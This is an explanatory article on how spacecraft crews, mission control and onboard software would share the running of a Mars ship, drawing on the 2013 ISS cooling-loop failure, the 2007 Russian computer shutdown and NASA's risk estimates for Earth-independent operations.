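# How crews and AI share the running of a ship on long missions

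## Who runs a crewed spacecraft today, and what distance changes

Human spaceflight depends on a crew aboard the spacecraft and a much larger team on the ground, called mission control. Mission control monitors the spacecraft, sends it commands and directs the response when something breaks. People have lived aboard the International Space Station (ISS), a laboratory in low orbit around the Earth, since November 2000, and mission control does most of the work of running it. This arrangement depends on a good radio link, which lets the crew ask a question and hear the answer within seconds. A signal between Earth and Mars takes minutes, and for two or three weeks of a mission it may not get through at all. A crew of about four would then have to run the ship with whatever help the software aboard could give.

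### The ship's systems and the people who run them

NASA's *The International Space Station* (2018), written by flight directors, lists six core systems that keep the station working and its crew alive: power, computers, communications, attitude control (holding the station at the right angle in space), thermal control and life support. Four consoles in the Houston control room cover all six, and a fifth covers the station's orbit.

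| System | What it does | Console |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Solar arrays run the station and charge batteries for the dark part of each orbit | SPARTAN |
| External cooling | Carries heat out to radiators, which shed it into space | SPARTAN |
| Life support and internal cooling | Makes oxygen, removes carbon dioxide, recycles water, moves air and heat | ETHOS |
| Attitude control | Holds or changes the station's orientation | ADCO |
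| Computers and communications | Carry commands and measurements around the station and to the ground | CRONUS |
| Orbit | Engine burns keep the station on its planned path and clear of debris | TOPO |

Mission control's front room holds 15 to 20 specialists, according to Parisi, McTigue and colleagues in *The Impact of Delayed Communication on NASA's Human-Systems Operations*. They are backed by support rooms and a separate engineering team, drawn largely from Boeing, the space station's main contractor. In the daytime, the whole group numbers more than 80 people. Wu, in the 2025 NASA presentation *When Earth Is A Pale Blue Dot*, estimates their combined console experience at about 660 years across 22 specialties. On nights and weekends, controllers outside the core systems can go home and stay on call, but a flight director is always on duty.

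Most of the commanding happens on the ground too. Space Shuttle astronauts flew their vehicle largely by throwing switches, and Houston sent fewer than 500 commands on a typical day. Control teams around the world now send the station about 50,000 a day, which leaves the crew more time for research. Astronauts can still check and operate most systems themselves, using up to eight laptops plugged into the station's main computers. But when a procedure does not match what they see, they usually call the ground and ask. In the NASA podcast *Mission Control* (2025), the controller for medical and exercise equipment describes answering such questions all day. Controllers at that console can even switch the crew's treadmill off and on again from Houston.

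Software aboard handles the tasks that need the fastest response. The station's computers check for failures and raise alarms in four classes. NASA counts about 80 possible emergencies (fire, rapid loss of air, toxic air), 800 warnings, 2,300 cautions and 6,100 advisories, most of which mean only that a part with a backup has failed.

The computers handle some faults themselves, using software that engineers call fault detection, isolation and recovery. It detects a fault, finds the failed part and puts the ship in a safe state. The American segment's three command computers work in a similar way. One runs as the primary, a second stands ready and a third waits in reserve. If the primary fails, the second takes over almost at once and mission control sorts out the remaining settings. Such software is quick and predictable, but it covers only the faults its designers foresaw. Parisi and colleagues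 point out that unforeseen faults are diagnosed by experts on the ground, who also have data the crew lacks.

### Monitoring, control and authority

Monitoring means watching data to learn the ship's state. Control means issuing the commands that change that state. Authority is the right to make the decision, whoever carries it out. The three are easy to confuse because people in Houston often do all of them in the same room.

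One team can monitor the station's orientation while another controls it. The American segment turns the station with four large spinning wheels and the Russian segment uses thrusters, but only one segment can be in control at a time. In NASA's *Mission Control* (2025), an episode on the station's motion and power, the attitude controller Krista Farrell explains that both teams always have some view of both systems. For a large manoeuvre, Houston hands control to Moscow and continues monitoring.

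Written flight rules determine who has authority. They record decisions that managers and controllers agreed on in advance. One rule puts a flight director, in Houston or Moscow, in charge of the station's operations at all times. If the rules do not cover an event, the flight director consults the station's managers when there is time, and otherwise acts to protect the crew and the vehicle. One person, the capsule communicator, speaks to the crew for the whole team. In NASA's *Mission Control* (2025), the communicator Amy Dill describes getting the flight director's approval, sometimes just a nod, before each message.

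The station also has a commander, who works under the flight director. A US federal regulation, eCFR's *Code of Conduct for the International Space Station Crew*, requires NASA's astronauts to obey the commander's orders. So outside an emergency, an astronaut may be able to shut down a pump from a laptop but have no authority to do it. If the radio link fails, the flight director still has that authority but can't send the command.

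### Delay and blackout

A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon. Apollo crews worked with a round trip of about three seconds, and Parisi and colleagues give an expected 4 to 14 seconds for Artemis, NASA's current lunar programme. For Mars, the one-way delay ranges from about 3 minutes, when the planets are closest, to about 22. A crew at Mars would spend little time near the low end of that range. In *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions*, McBrayer, Chai and Judd tracked the delay along four possible routes for a mission leaving Earth in 2039. During the stay at Mars, it was between 15 and 21 minutes each way.

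Suppose a crew 20 light-minutes from Earth notices at 12:00 that carbon dioxide in the cabin is rising, and asks Houston what to do. The question arrives at 12:20. If a controller answers immediately, the crew hears the answer at 12:40, but it is based on the cabin's condition at 12:00. Diagnosis often takes more than one exchange. If Houston first asks the crew to feel whether air is coming out of a certain vent, its advice can't reach them before 13:20, even if nobody takes any time to think.

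Mars missions also face communication blackouts. About every 26 months, Earth and Mars are on opposite sides of the Sun, and charged particles around the Sun garble signals that pass close to it. *Communications with Curiosity during solar conjunction* describes how engineers stop sending commands to the Mars rover for about two weeks each time and load its plans in advance. A rover can do less work during a blackout, but a crew would still need to keep life support running and deal with equipment failures without relying on Earth.

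Two weeks is also the usual figure for the longest blackout on a crewed mission, as in Vera's *From Space to Street* (2025), but it looks too low for some missions. McBrayer and colleagues found blackouts of about 13 days for missions with a long stay at Mars, but 20 or 21 days for missions that stay only 30 to 50 days. On those shorter stays, the blackout comes a couple of months into the journey home. These figures assume that the radio link fails when the line of sight from Earth comes within 2 degrees of the Sun, which gives an average blackout of about 12 days for Mars itself. A higher-frequency link that worked to within 1 degree would cut that average to about 3 days, while a limit of 3 degrees would raise it to nearly 20. A relay satellite sharing Earth's orbit around the Sun, well ahead of Earth or behind it, could keep a path open throughout, but it would add about five minutes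 to the delay each way.

### What passes to the crew

Wu describes how duties move from mission control to the crew as the round-trip signal delay grows. At a second and a half, mission control can do nearly everything. At about three seconds, the crew has to do the piloting, as in Apollo 11's manual landing on the Moon. At five to ten seconds, mission control can no longer talk an astronaut through a complicated task in real time. At one to five minutes, the crew makes urgent decisions alone, such as how to restart a vital system that has shut down. By about ten minutes, the crew must also find the cause of a dangerous fault, and mission control handles only analysis and strategy.

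Wu calls these times notional. There is little research on the long delays. Of the 22 experimental papers in the review by Parisi and colleagues, four studied problem solving under a Mars-like delay. All four used a delay of five minutes each way, so none tested 22 minutes.

Four people cannot simply learn the jobs of 80. Wu gives today's ratio as ten months of training for each month of flight. At that ratio, a two-year mission would require twenty years of training, but flight-operations experts think a Mars crew should spend about two years at most. The crew may also split up. In the reference mission that McBrayer and colleagues used, two of the four go down to the surface for 30 days while the other two look after the ship. From its assumed orbit, and without relay satellites, the ship would have a line of sight to the sample landing site for only about a third of each Martian day.

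The plan therefore relies on software, but vehicle automation is different from crew autonomy. Crew autonomy is the crew's freedom and ability to decide and act without the ground. Vehicle automation is the set of functions that the ship's software carries out without a person doing them. Either can increase without the other. A small crew with simple equipment and good training might need neither Houston nor much software, while a Mars crew could operate without Houston yet be unable to keep its air clean without computers. The Mars crew would have replaced its dependence on Houston with a dependence on software, which may be harder to question. A controller can explain over the radio why a valve should be shut, but software can provide that explanation only if someone has built it to.

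### Stages and levels of automation

How much a crew depends on software is hard to express as a single number, because software can take over different parts of a job. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided the job into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each of these four stages can have more or less automation. The example of rising carbon dioxide can illustrate all four.

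At a low level of automation, an astronaut gathers information by carrying a hand-held meter from module to module. At a high level, software collects readings from the whole ship and selects which ones to display. This selection matters more than it would on Earth because air does not mix by itself in weightlessness. Fans have to push it around, and if one stops, stale gas can collect behind it, where there may be no sensor.

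Analysis can be as simple as a graph of carbon dioxide levels that the astronaut interprets. A slightly more advanced system sounds an alarm when the level reaches a fixed limit. A more capable program would estimate when the gas will reach a harmful level and identify the likely cause, such as a failing scrubber (the machine that removes carbon dioxide from the air) rather than a blocked duct.

The next step is to choose a response. The software might list options, such as starting a second scrubber, restarting a fan, or asking the crew to stop exercising for a while, or it might select one itself. An astronaut can then carry out the choice by sending each command by hand, or the software can open the valves and start the second scrubber.

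The idea of levels is older than the four stages. Sheridan and William Verplank set out a ten-step scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on remotely operated underwater vehicles. The scale runs from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human. Most of the hard design choices lie in between. Software could recommend the second scrubber and wait for approval, start it unless somebody objects within two minutes, or start it and report afterwards. If the crew is asleep, waiting for approval lets the gas keep rising until someone wakes, while the two-minute rule lets the switch happen without anyone reviewing it.

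A design can have a high level of automation at one stage and a low level at another. Decision support is software that informs or recommends but leaves the action to a person. The program that swaps the station's command computers is highly automated at every stage, but only for a short list of faults. Leaving the final action to a person is often the cautious choice, but it protects the crew only if that person can check the earlier stages. An astronaut who approves the second scrubber based only on the software's reading and diagnosis has not checked much. Human oversight means that a person checks an automated system and can correct or stop it. This requires some information about the cabin that does not come from the software. The person must also use that information, and people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without checking it enough.

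### What counts as AI

In *Comparison and synthesis of two aerospace case studies to develop human-autonomy teaming*, Tokadlı and Dorneich (2023) distinguish automation, which does what it was programmed to do, from autonomous systems, which can set goals, learn and act with little or no human direction. (The term "crew autonomy" refers to the autonomy of the people, not the machine.) In one of their studies, twenty pilots flew a simulator with a prototype software co-pilot, and in discussions afterwards they struggled to tell automation and autonomy apart.

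AI for spacecraft operations includes programs on both sides of that line. The oldest kind is the rule-based fault model, which engineers write by hand. One rule might be to suspect the scrubber if carbon dioxide rises while the fans run normally. With enough time, anyone can read the rules and trace how the program reached its conclusion. If the rules don't cover a fault, the program gives no diagnosis or a wrong one. Machine-learning monitors instead learn from past data what normal readings look like. They flag departures from normal, including some that no engineer foresaw, but often give little indication of the cause.

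Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn from very large collections of text and answer in ordinary sentences. An astronaut could describe an odd noise behind a panel to one and ask which procedure applies, much as a station crew now asks mission control in Houston. The model may well find the right procedure, but it may also give a wrong instruction that reads as smoothly as a correct one. An astronaut 20 light-minutes from the nearest specialist would have to notice the error.

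## The station's 2013 cooling failure, replayed on the way to Mars

On 11 December 2013, one of the International Space Station's two external cooling loops failed, putting roughly half the equipment aboard at risk of overheating. Mission control handled almost all of the response from the ground, and the crew's main job was to replace the broken unit on spacewalks. NASA researchers have since worked through the same failure as if it had happened to four astronauts on the way to Mars. NASA bases much of its argument for onboard diagnostic software on that exercise and on a count of how often the station has had urgent failures.

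### A valve that would not close

Water loops inside the station collect heat from people and electronics and pass it through heat exchangers to two loops of liquid ammonia, A and B, which carry it to the radiators. The ammonia loops run outside the hull because ammonia is toxic. According to NASA's *ISS Columbus Heat Exchanger Close Call Investigation Case Study*, a valve in each loop mixes cold ammonia from the radiators with warm ammonia that has bypassed them, which normally keeps the loop at about 4°C.

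At 14:23 GMT, the station's fault-detection software found that loop A was too cold and shut down its pump. *Extreme Problem Solving II*, by Parisi, McTigue and colleagues, describes how the thermal controller in Houston began working on the loop while other controllers looked at how a long shutdown would affect their own systems. The controllers told the crew to carry on as normal. The crew's work that day included rehearsing the capture of a cargo ship with the robotic arm and inspecting damaged teeth on a treadmill belt, according to NASA's *ISS Daily Summary Report* (2013).

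In *On-Orbit Engineering and Vehicle Integration*, Heimerdinger compiled a timeline from the controllers' logs. Houston restarted the pump at 14:53 and commanded the valve to bypass the radiators completely, which should have warmed the loop, but it stayed cold. By about 21:00, engineers suspected that the valve was about 17 degrees further open than it should have been. The ammonia's temperature fell to around −32°C.

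One loop cannot cool the whole station. Controllers moved some equipment to loop B, increased that loop's flow and switched off other equipment, a step called load shedding. They shut down a control computer and three power converters in the Node 2 module. Those converters also feed the European and Japanese laboratories, so many experiments stopped too. *NASA ISS On-Orbit Status 12 December 2013* (Boucher, 2013) reported that half the power loads in the three modules were off by the next day. If loop B had then failed, the station would have had no external cooling.

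Controllers spent hours moving the valve through its whole range, five degrees at a time, and watching for any change in the loop. They turned its power off and on, sent commands by a different route and stopped the pump to see how the valve behaved at low flow. None of this fixed the valve, but they found a way to manage without it, using heaters on the ammonia lines and a second valve that normally only opens or shuts. This brought the loop back to a normal temperature, but managers decided to replace the pump module, which contained the faulty valve, instead of relying on the workaround until the following month. Parisi, Panontin and colleagues report in *Effects of Communication Delay on Human Spaceflight Missions* that four shifts of controllers and engineers worked around the clock for 12 days.

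Astronauts Rick Mastracchio and Mike Hopkins did the repair outside the station. They and their planners could draw on a similar pump failure in 2010, which took three spacewalks to fix, according to Explore Deep Space.

### The heat exchanger nobody was watching

While everyone was working on the valve, a more dangerous problem developed in the heat exchanger that serves Columbus, the European laboratory. The station's software had automatically sent loop A's ammonia around the exchanger through a bypass line, but the ammonia was so cold that it chilled the exchanger anyway. Controllers then stopped the water flowing through the exchanger, believing this was the safe choice, but this let it get colder. The exchanger had heaters, but they were off, and no flight rule or procedure called for turning them on.

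If the water had frozen, it could have cracked the barrier between the two fluids and let high-pressure ammonia into the water loop, and from there into the cabin. The crew could not have cleaned up the ammonia and would have had to abandon the American segment. NASA classifies such a rupture as a catastrophic failure that could kill the crew.

It is unclear how close the water came to freezing. Heimerdinger's timeline shows the indicated temperature falling from about 19.2 to 2.8°C, while NASA's case study puts the water below 0°C. No sensor directly measured the temperature in the exchanger's core. Engineers eventually noticed the low reading and turned on the heaters, but only understood the danger afterwards.

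The ground team had plenty of people, but the way it divided the work left a gap. "We were all there and we all missed it," said Brian Derkowski, who led the investigation. Controllers at one console monitored the water side of the exchanger, and those at another monitored the ammonia side. The Columbus controllers monitored their own water loops but not the exchanger's performance.

This near miss is some evidence for automated monitoring. Software that tracked every temperature could have flagged the falling temperature while the controllers were busy with the valve. But the investigators found that engineers' thermal models did not cover a long flow of very cold ammonia through the bypass line, so a monitor that relied on those models could have missed the danger too.

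### The same failure 20 light-minutes from Earth

*Safe Human Expeditions Beyond Low Earth Orbit (LEO)* (Valinia, Allen and colleagues, 2022) explains how NASA built the Mars version. The team read more than 90 documents from the 2013 failure and laid out who did what and when. They then assigned the urgent steps to a crew with a 20-minute signal delay each way. To check that the result was plausible, they interviewed flight controllers, including one who had worked on the real failure.

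The replay was an exercise on paper, without a crew or a simulator. The team assumed an unbroken radio link and a crew that got every step right. The replay therefore shows what a crew would have to do, but not how likely the crew would be to succeed. The researchers chose the case because it was urgent and affected a vital system, so it is harder than a typical fault.

In 2013, Houston restarted the pump within half an hour. On the way to Mars, Houston's advice would take at least 40 minutes to reach the crew. Controllers would not send commands directly to the ship either, because they would be acting on old data and would have to wait another 40 minutes to see the result.

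The crew would first get more than 30 alarms in half an hour, from several systems. One stopped pump would have caused most of them, but the crew would have to work that out, then check the equipment on the loop and decide what would overheat first. Station crews have little practice at this. Buckland, Parisi and colleagues note in *NASA'S Identified Risk of Adverse Outcomes Due to Inadequate Human-Systems Integration Architecture* that astronauts aboard the station typically cannot access the data that controllers monitor, because nobody expects them to monitor it.

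The amount of data is also far too large for four people. The station generates about 300,000 readings every ten seconds and sends 30,000 of them to the ground. Valinia and colleagues estimate that flight controllers spend about 1,440 hours a day monitoring the data. Four astronauts who did nothing but monitor and sleep could manage 64 hours. Software could combine readings from different sensors, detect unusual changes and group the alarms that have a common cause. A crew might then see one message about the pump, with a list of the equipment that would overheat soonest.

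Diagnosis would be harder. After restarting the pump, the crew would command the valve to full bypass and might reasonably assume the loop was safe. But the valve would still be letting in cold ammonia, which could freeze a heat exchanger. In 2013, engineers with years of experience with the system looked for the cause in the valve's manufacturing records and past behaviour, which were available only on the ground.

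A Mars crew would need those records aboard, and an explanation of how the loop should behave. Software could calculate the temperature expected at full bypass and compare it with the measured one. A large gap would suggest a stuck valve, though a faulty sensor could also cause it. The crew could then move the valve in small steps, as Houston did, and see whether the temperature changed. The comparison depends on the quality of the software's model of the loop, and in 2013 the engineers' model was incomplete.

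The crew would also have to act before it fully understood the fault. Leaving the pump off would let equipment overheat, while running it with a stuck valve could freeze the loop. In the replay, one astronaut restarts the pump, a second checks each step, and the other two decide which equipment to switch off, which occupies the whole crew. Asking Houston about an unclear step would take at least 40 minutes. Vera calls existing procedures "one failure deep", so they may not fit a ship on which something else has already broken. Software could find the relevant procedures and estimate how much time each option leaves. The ship's commander would decide, since there would be no time to consult the flight director.

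The crew could replace the pump only if they had brought a spare, because nobody could send one. Ground controllers normally talk spacewalkers through a complicated repair, but on a Mars ship a crewmate inside would have to do this. In NASA's *Expanding the Human Factors Toolbox* (2025), a computer model of a spacewalk on the Martian surface predicted an unacceptably high workload for one person doing the controllers' essential tasks at the station's usual pace.

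### How often a crew might face this

The station had 67 high-priority anomalies between 2001 and 2019, according to *Risk trade-space analysis for safe human expeditions to Mars* (Valinia, Folta and colleagues, 2023), though Vera gives 68. Of the 67, 33 were failures in the station's own systems that needed urgent diagnosis, or about 1.7 a year. Three or four of these failures happened each year during the first six years, or 18 to 24 in total, so the rate in later years must have been only about one a year.

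The Poisson model, a standard way to turn such a rate into a probability, assumes that failures are independent and equally likely at any time. If a mission averages *m* failures, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−*m*). At 1.7 urgent anomalies a year, a mission of two and a half years would average 4.25, so the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−4.25), or 98.6%. For a 400-day mission, *m* is about 1.86 and the chance is about 84%.

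| Urgent anomalies per year | Expected in 2.5 years | Chance of at least one in 2.5 years | Chance of at least one in 400 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (station's first six years) | 8.75 | Over 99.9% | 98% |
| 1.7 (station's average) | 4.25 | 98.6% | 84% |
| 1 (roughly the station's later years) | 2.5 | 92% | 67% |
| 0.17 (ten times better than average) | 0.43 | 35% | 17% |

These figures assume that a Mars ship would fail about as often as the station, which may be wrong. The station is very large, and astronauts were still assembling it during its first years. A smaller ship could have fewer parts to go wrong. But a Mars ship would be new, and its whole mission could fall within the early period when the station had most of its trouble. Failures may also be linked, because one broken part can damage another.

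A more serious weakness is that a crew may not have to solve every urgent anomaly alone. The argument for onboard diagnosis depends on failures that cause harm before advice can arrive. Valinia and colleagues assume that some will do so within 40 to 50 minutes, but they do not say how many of the 33 were that fast. If only a quarter were, a crew could expect about one such failure on a two-and-a-half-year mission, with a 65% chance of at least one. That risk would still be high, but well below 98.6%.

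NASA's estimates vary. In 2022, Valinia and colleagues put the chance of a serious problem of uncertain origin during Mars transit at over 50%, which they called conservative. In 2025, NASA put the chance of at least one unforeseen, fast-acting failure that could lead to the loss of the crew or the mission at over 99%. At the station's average rate, the chance over a nine-month transit would be only 72%. The 2025 figure must be based on a higher rate or a longer period, but NASA's article gives neither.

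The same article estimates how reliable the crew's response would have to be. If crews responded successfully to 90%, 95% or 98% of these failures, the estimated chance of losing the crew or the mission was above 1%, which NASA rates as very high. The chance fell below 0.1% only at a success rate of 99.985%, or about one unsuccessful response in 6,700.

The Poisson model gives similar results. With 4.25 failures expected and a 98% success rate, a crew has about an 8% chance of failing to resolve at least one. At 99.985%, the chance is about 0.06%. Treating every failed response as a disaster is too pessimistic, because a crew may get a second try, as Houston did with the valve. But showing that a crew meets the 99.985% standard would take thousands of realistic emergencies, more than any training programme could provide.

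### Why NASA rates the risk as high

NASA's Human System Risk Board tracks about 30 risks to astronauts and ranks each by likelihood and consequences. Most are risks to health and performance, such as bone loss or radiation. One is titled "Risk of Adverse Outcomes Due to Inadequate Human-Systems Integration Architecture". The architecture is the arrangement of crew, ship, ground experts, data and displays that keeps a mission going. Buckland and colleagues describe the risk more simply, as the risk that the crew will not be able to keep the vehicle working.

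The board rates this risk red, its highest category, for Mars missions and for lunar missions longer than 30 days. The evidence includes the station's record and that of Apollo, where 10 of the 11 crewed missions had significant anomalies in which the crew relied heavily on experts in Houston. Buckland and colleagues conclude that the chance of a serious malfunction or error is above 10% even on a mission of less than 30 days. Mission control can usually prevent the worst consequences when a crew is close to Earth. NASA's *Risk of Adverse Mission Outcomes Due to Earth Independent Human-Systems Operations* shows that the agency had renamed the risk by September 2025.

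The evidence that failures will happen is much better than the evidence about how crews would cope. Valinia and colleagues' 2023 paper graphs risk over a Mars mission. The line for the chance of a significant anomaly uses the station's average rate. The line for anomalies that the crew cannot resolve is hypothetical, as is a lower line for a crew with better onboard tools. The paper labels these trends "notional". Nobody has measured how much the tools would lower the risk, and according to the 2022 report, NASA has not adequately characterised the size of the risk itself.

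Many of these papers also share authors. Alonso Vera, Megan Parisi, Kaitlin McTigue and Tina Panontin all worked on the cooling replay, on Buckland and colleagues' account of the risk and on the 2023 study. So the papers' agreement is not independent confirmation, although the station's failure record would be the same whoever analysed it.

### Alternatives to onboard software

Building a more reliable ship would help, but one ten times more reliable than the station would still have a 35% chance of at least one urgent anomaly in two and a half years. Cutting that chance to 1% would take a ship more than 400 times more reliable than the station. Valinia and colleagues argue that testing and backup parts protect only against failures that engineers have thought of.

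The 2013 case fits that argument only partly. Engineers knew that pump modules could fail, since one had failed in 2010 and the station carried spares. They had missed how very cold ammonia could affect the Columbus heat exchanger. A better thermal model, a sensor in the right place and a rule about the heaters might have removed the most dangerous part of the event. These ordinary engineering improvements do not require AI.

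A ship could also be easier to repair. The faulty valve was outside the hull and inside a larger unit, so nobody could look at it or test it by hand. Valinia and colleagues recommend equipment that a crew can reach, diagnose and fix without replacing the whole unit. Such equipment could shorten a repair that took Houston 12 days, but the crew would still have to work out in the first hour what had gone wrong.

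Faster travel would leave less time for things to fail. The round trips of about 400 days considered in the 2023 study would cut the expected number of anomalies by a factor of two to three. They would also reduce the crew's exposure to radiation and weightlessness, which is a strong reason to want them in any case. But the signal delay depends on distance, so help from Houston would take just as long to arrive. Such a trip would also need much more propellant, probably from depots sent ahead, and perhaps new kinds of engine. The extra complexity could create new faults.

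A larger crew could do more work and would have more kinds of expertise. NASA's 2025 modelling suggests that four astronauts may be too few even for routine work. On a nine-month transit, a Mars crew would need more than six astronauts to provide as many working hours as a four-person station crew, because it would have to do jobs that people on the ground do now. NASA has not treated the crew size as settled, and the models are meant to help decide it. But two or three more astronauts would not bring the knowledge of 80 specialists, and the ship would need more food, air and living space for each of them. Valinia and colleagues suggest that matching the expertise on the ground would take a crew of more than 100.

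Better training has a similar limit. To replace the ground team, each of four astronauts would have to do the monitoring and urgent work of 8 to 21 people, around the clock. Valinia and colleagues estimate that four typical astronauts would have about 91 years of relevant experience between them, spread over many subjects, while the ground team has 660 years on specific systems. Skills also fade over a long mission unless the crew keeps practising. Training is still essential, because an astronaut who does not understand the cooling loop cannot judge whether the software has diagnosed a fault in it correctly.

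The last alternative is to keep relying on Houston and accept the delay, which would remove much of the conversation that crews and the ground have had in past emergencies. During a docking problem on Apollo 14, they exchanged 154 messages in an hour and 44 minutes. Research on teamwork suggests that even a 50-second delay each way substantially affects complex, fast-moving tasks. Parisi and colleagues' review of NASA's simulated missions repeatedly found that the crew and mission control can quickly end up with different ideas of what is happening. These experiments may understate the problem, because few included a fault as urgent and complicated as the one in 2013.

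Even so, much of the work on the cooling loop could have gone ahead despite the communication delay. Engineers could test a valve in five-degree steps with 40 minutes between a question and its answer, though it would take much longer. They could also study the valve's records, plan a spacewalk and work out how to use the heaters. The crew would be on its own mainly in the first few hours, when it would have to restart the pump, shed loads and keep the loop from freezing. The case for onboard software is therefore narrower than the comparison between 4 astronauts and 80 experts suggests. During a communication blackout, however, the crew would have to do the slower work as well.

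### What NASA wants the software to do

All these NASA studies call for software that helps the crew rather than replacing it. Parisi and colleagues write that machines will not replace human innovation, but could help people monitor data, recognise patterns and find the right information in time. In 2022, Valinia and colleagues gave a technical reason for keeping the crew's role. They wrote that AI was good at finding patterns in large amounts of data but poor at reasoning about the causes of a new problem, and they did not expect this reasoning to improve enough in time for NASA's planned missions.

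That forecast is now out of date, because AI has become far better at working through unfamiliar technical problems since IBM's Watson, their best-known example of a system that could answer questions from text. Some of their other concerns do not depend on how well AI reasons. A new ship would have little operating data from which software could learn, and computers that can withstand radiation in space were much less powerful than those on the ground. When something goes wrong, software whose actions people cannot follow can also add to their work. And a program cannot detect that a pipe is cold unless it has a sensor there. Vera suggests having the crew act as sensors, propose hypotheses, and be able to stop the software from acting.

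NASA's Mars Campaign Office runs a programme on Earth-independent operations. In Vera's 2025 outline, onboard systems automate as much as they safely can, the crew works with them on whatever they cannot handle, and the ground manages everything that is not urgent. In January 2026, NASA asked American companies and other organisations what they could offer for anomaly response (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *NASA seeks industry input on AI-driven anomaly response for Earth-independent crewed missions*, 2026). The request was for planning only and offered no contract, and replies were due by 18 February. NASA is evaluating anomaly-response tools on simulated data, test equipment and station data, with demonstrations on power distribution, urine processing and carbon dioxide removal.

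NASA asked for more than the help with monitoring and trends that Valinia and colleagues had recommended. It also wanted software that could suggest causes for a fault, estimate its own uncertainty, predict how soon the fault would do harm, write and check new procedures, and explain itself clearly to a crew under pressure. In 2013, such software might have found the heater workaround sooner than Houston did. But it might also have recommended stopping the water to the Columbus heat exchanger, as the official procedure did, and four busy astronauts would have had to spot the mistake before the water froze.

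## The station's computer failure of June 2007 and the difficulty of switching off

An astronaut who notices a software error needs some way to overrule the software, and the last resort is to switch it off. In June 2007, the space station unexpectedly had to operate without the main computers of its Russian segment, which shut down and would not restart. Ten people were aboard, and it took more than two days to find a way to keep the computers running.

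### What stopped working

The Russian segment had two main computers. The central computer ran equipment such as the oxygen generator and the carbon dioxide scrubber. The terminal computer handled guidance and fired the thrusters that turn the station. Each computer had three identical units, called lanes, and any one lane could do the whole job. The European Space Agency (ESA), which supplied the computers, lists guidance, navigation and control for the entire station among their functions.

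The space shuttle Atlantis docked on 10 June, and its crew attached a new set of solar arrays the next day. *Station teams scramble to resolve computer glitch* (Harwood, 2007) reports that a crash on 12 June left only one lane working in each computer. This alone was not alarming, because lanes had often failed before, and the whole system restarted itself when the last one failed. On the morning of 13 June the last lanes failed, but the automatic restart did not work.

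The station could no longer fire its Russian thrusters. The oxygen generator, the scrubber and other environmental equipment stopped, and the module that housed the computers warmed to about 27°C, according to *More Progress Made to Recover Space Station Computers*. Lights, fans and communications kept working. Harwood (2007) reports in *NASA urges patience as Russians work on computer glitches* that another Russian module, Zarya, lost power because its solar arrays stopped tracking the Sun. As a precaution, Russian controllers switched the docked Soyuz capsule, the crew's lifeboat, to its own arrays and batteries.

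The American segment made up for most of the lost functions. It sent power to Zarya, replaced some of the lost life support, and held the station's orientation with its gyroscopes (large spinning wheels). But gyroscopes can absorb only so much turning force before they saturate, and then thrusters have to relieve them. Atlantis's thrusters could do this while it stayed docked. It was due to leave on 19 June, and its crew switched off equipment to save enough power to stay about one extra day.

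The thrusters were a more urgent problem than oxygen. *NASA Eyes Workarounds for Space Station Computer Glitch* reports that the station had enough oxygen for ten people for 56 days when Atlantis launched, which works out to about six months for the station's own crew of three. Engineers considered using the thrusters on the docked Soyuz and Progress spacecraft instead of the station's own. NASA's head of space operations, Bill Gerstenmaier, thought the shuttle could leave even if the computers were still down. In a message to the crews, NASA (2007) listed five teams at work in Houston, including one studying how to run the station without the Russian computers and another deciding what would force the crew to abandon it.

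### Jumper cables and a wet connector

Engineers suspected that connecting the new solar arrays had introduced electrical noise, small disturbances in the power supply that disrupted the computers. Harwood's (2007) running log for CBS News records that astronauts tested this idea by putting a signal analyser on the power cables, and found nothing badly wrong. Controllers then disconnected the computers from American power, but the computers still would not start properly.

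Russia had no communications satellites of its own, so its engineers could exchange data with the computers only while the station passed over a Russian ground station. On one attempt they left the power on and waited about an hour and a half for the next pass, longer than the 40 minutes a crew 20 light-minutes away would wait for an answer. The work still succeeded because the rest of the station kept everyone safe in the meantime.

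Engineers then turned to a circuit that was supposed to switch the computers off if their power became unstable. On 15 June, Moscow sent up a bypass procedure, and the station's commander, Fyodor Yurchikhin, and flight engineer Oleg Kotov used jumper cables to bypass the circuit. Four lanes started normally. Engineers had thought the other two were broken, but the same fix got them working the next day (NASA status report, 2007). The thrusters passed their test on 18 June, and Atlantis left on schedule.

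Nobody yet knew why the bypass had worked. The leading theory was that the growing station was picking up noise from the electrically charged gas it flies through. When the cosmonauts removed the jumpers from two spare lanes on 21 June, neither lane started, so the fault was still there. In July, *Engineers Close in on Source of ISS Computer Crash* reported odd cable readings and corrosion in an electronics box.

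James Oberg, a former mission controller, obtained NASA's internal reports and gave the final explanation in IEEE Spectrum's *Space Station* (2007). Yurchikhin and Kotov had taken the boxes and cabling apart and found wet, corroded pins on the power monitor's connector. The water had presumably come from a faulty dehumidifier nearby. The corrosion had short-circuited a single command line that could send "power off" to all three supposedly redundant units.

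The device that shut the computers down was meant to protect them. Its designers had treated "off" as the safe state, which makes sense for a computer in a power surge but not for a station that needs the computer to fire its thrusters.

Oberg wrote that such a failure on the way to Mars "probably would have been fatal". That may be too strong, because the repair used jumper cables that were already aboard, and the cosmonauts found the fault by sight and touch after their instruments had missed it. Replacement computers arrived in August, but the station had been working without them since June. On a Mars ship, the jumpers might have had to stay in place, leaving the computers less protected from a real surge. The greater danger is that the crew would have to survive the two or three days of repair without a shuttle, and perhaps without a second segment that had its own computers and gyroscopes.

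### When a crew can afford to switch off

A crew can safely switch a system off only if the ship can run without it long enough for them to repair it, replace it or take over its work. In 2007 the repair took less than three days, and Atlantis could stay for about six. If the station could have lasted only six hours without a computer, the crew could not safely have turned it off, even if they distrusted it.

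This limit would affect a crew's decisions long before an emergency. Suppose one program controls the air and cooling on a Mars ship, and the crew suspects it is misreading a sensor. They may be wrong about the sensor, but they will certainly lose the cooling if they switch the program off. They would probably leave it on. The more functions a program runs, the more evidence a crew will want before stopping it, so a formal override may be of little use in practice.

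How long a ship can manage without a system depends on what the system does. A crew might have months of stored oxygen but only hours before a warm cabin damages equipment. In 2007, flight controllers in Houston had to work out many of these limits after the computers failed. For a Mars ship, engineers could measure them before launch, and crews could practise running the ship with each system off.

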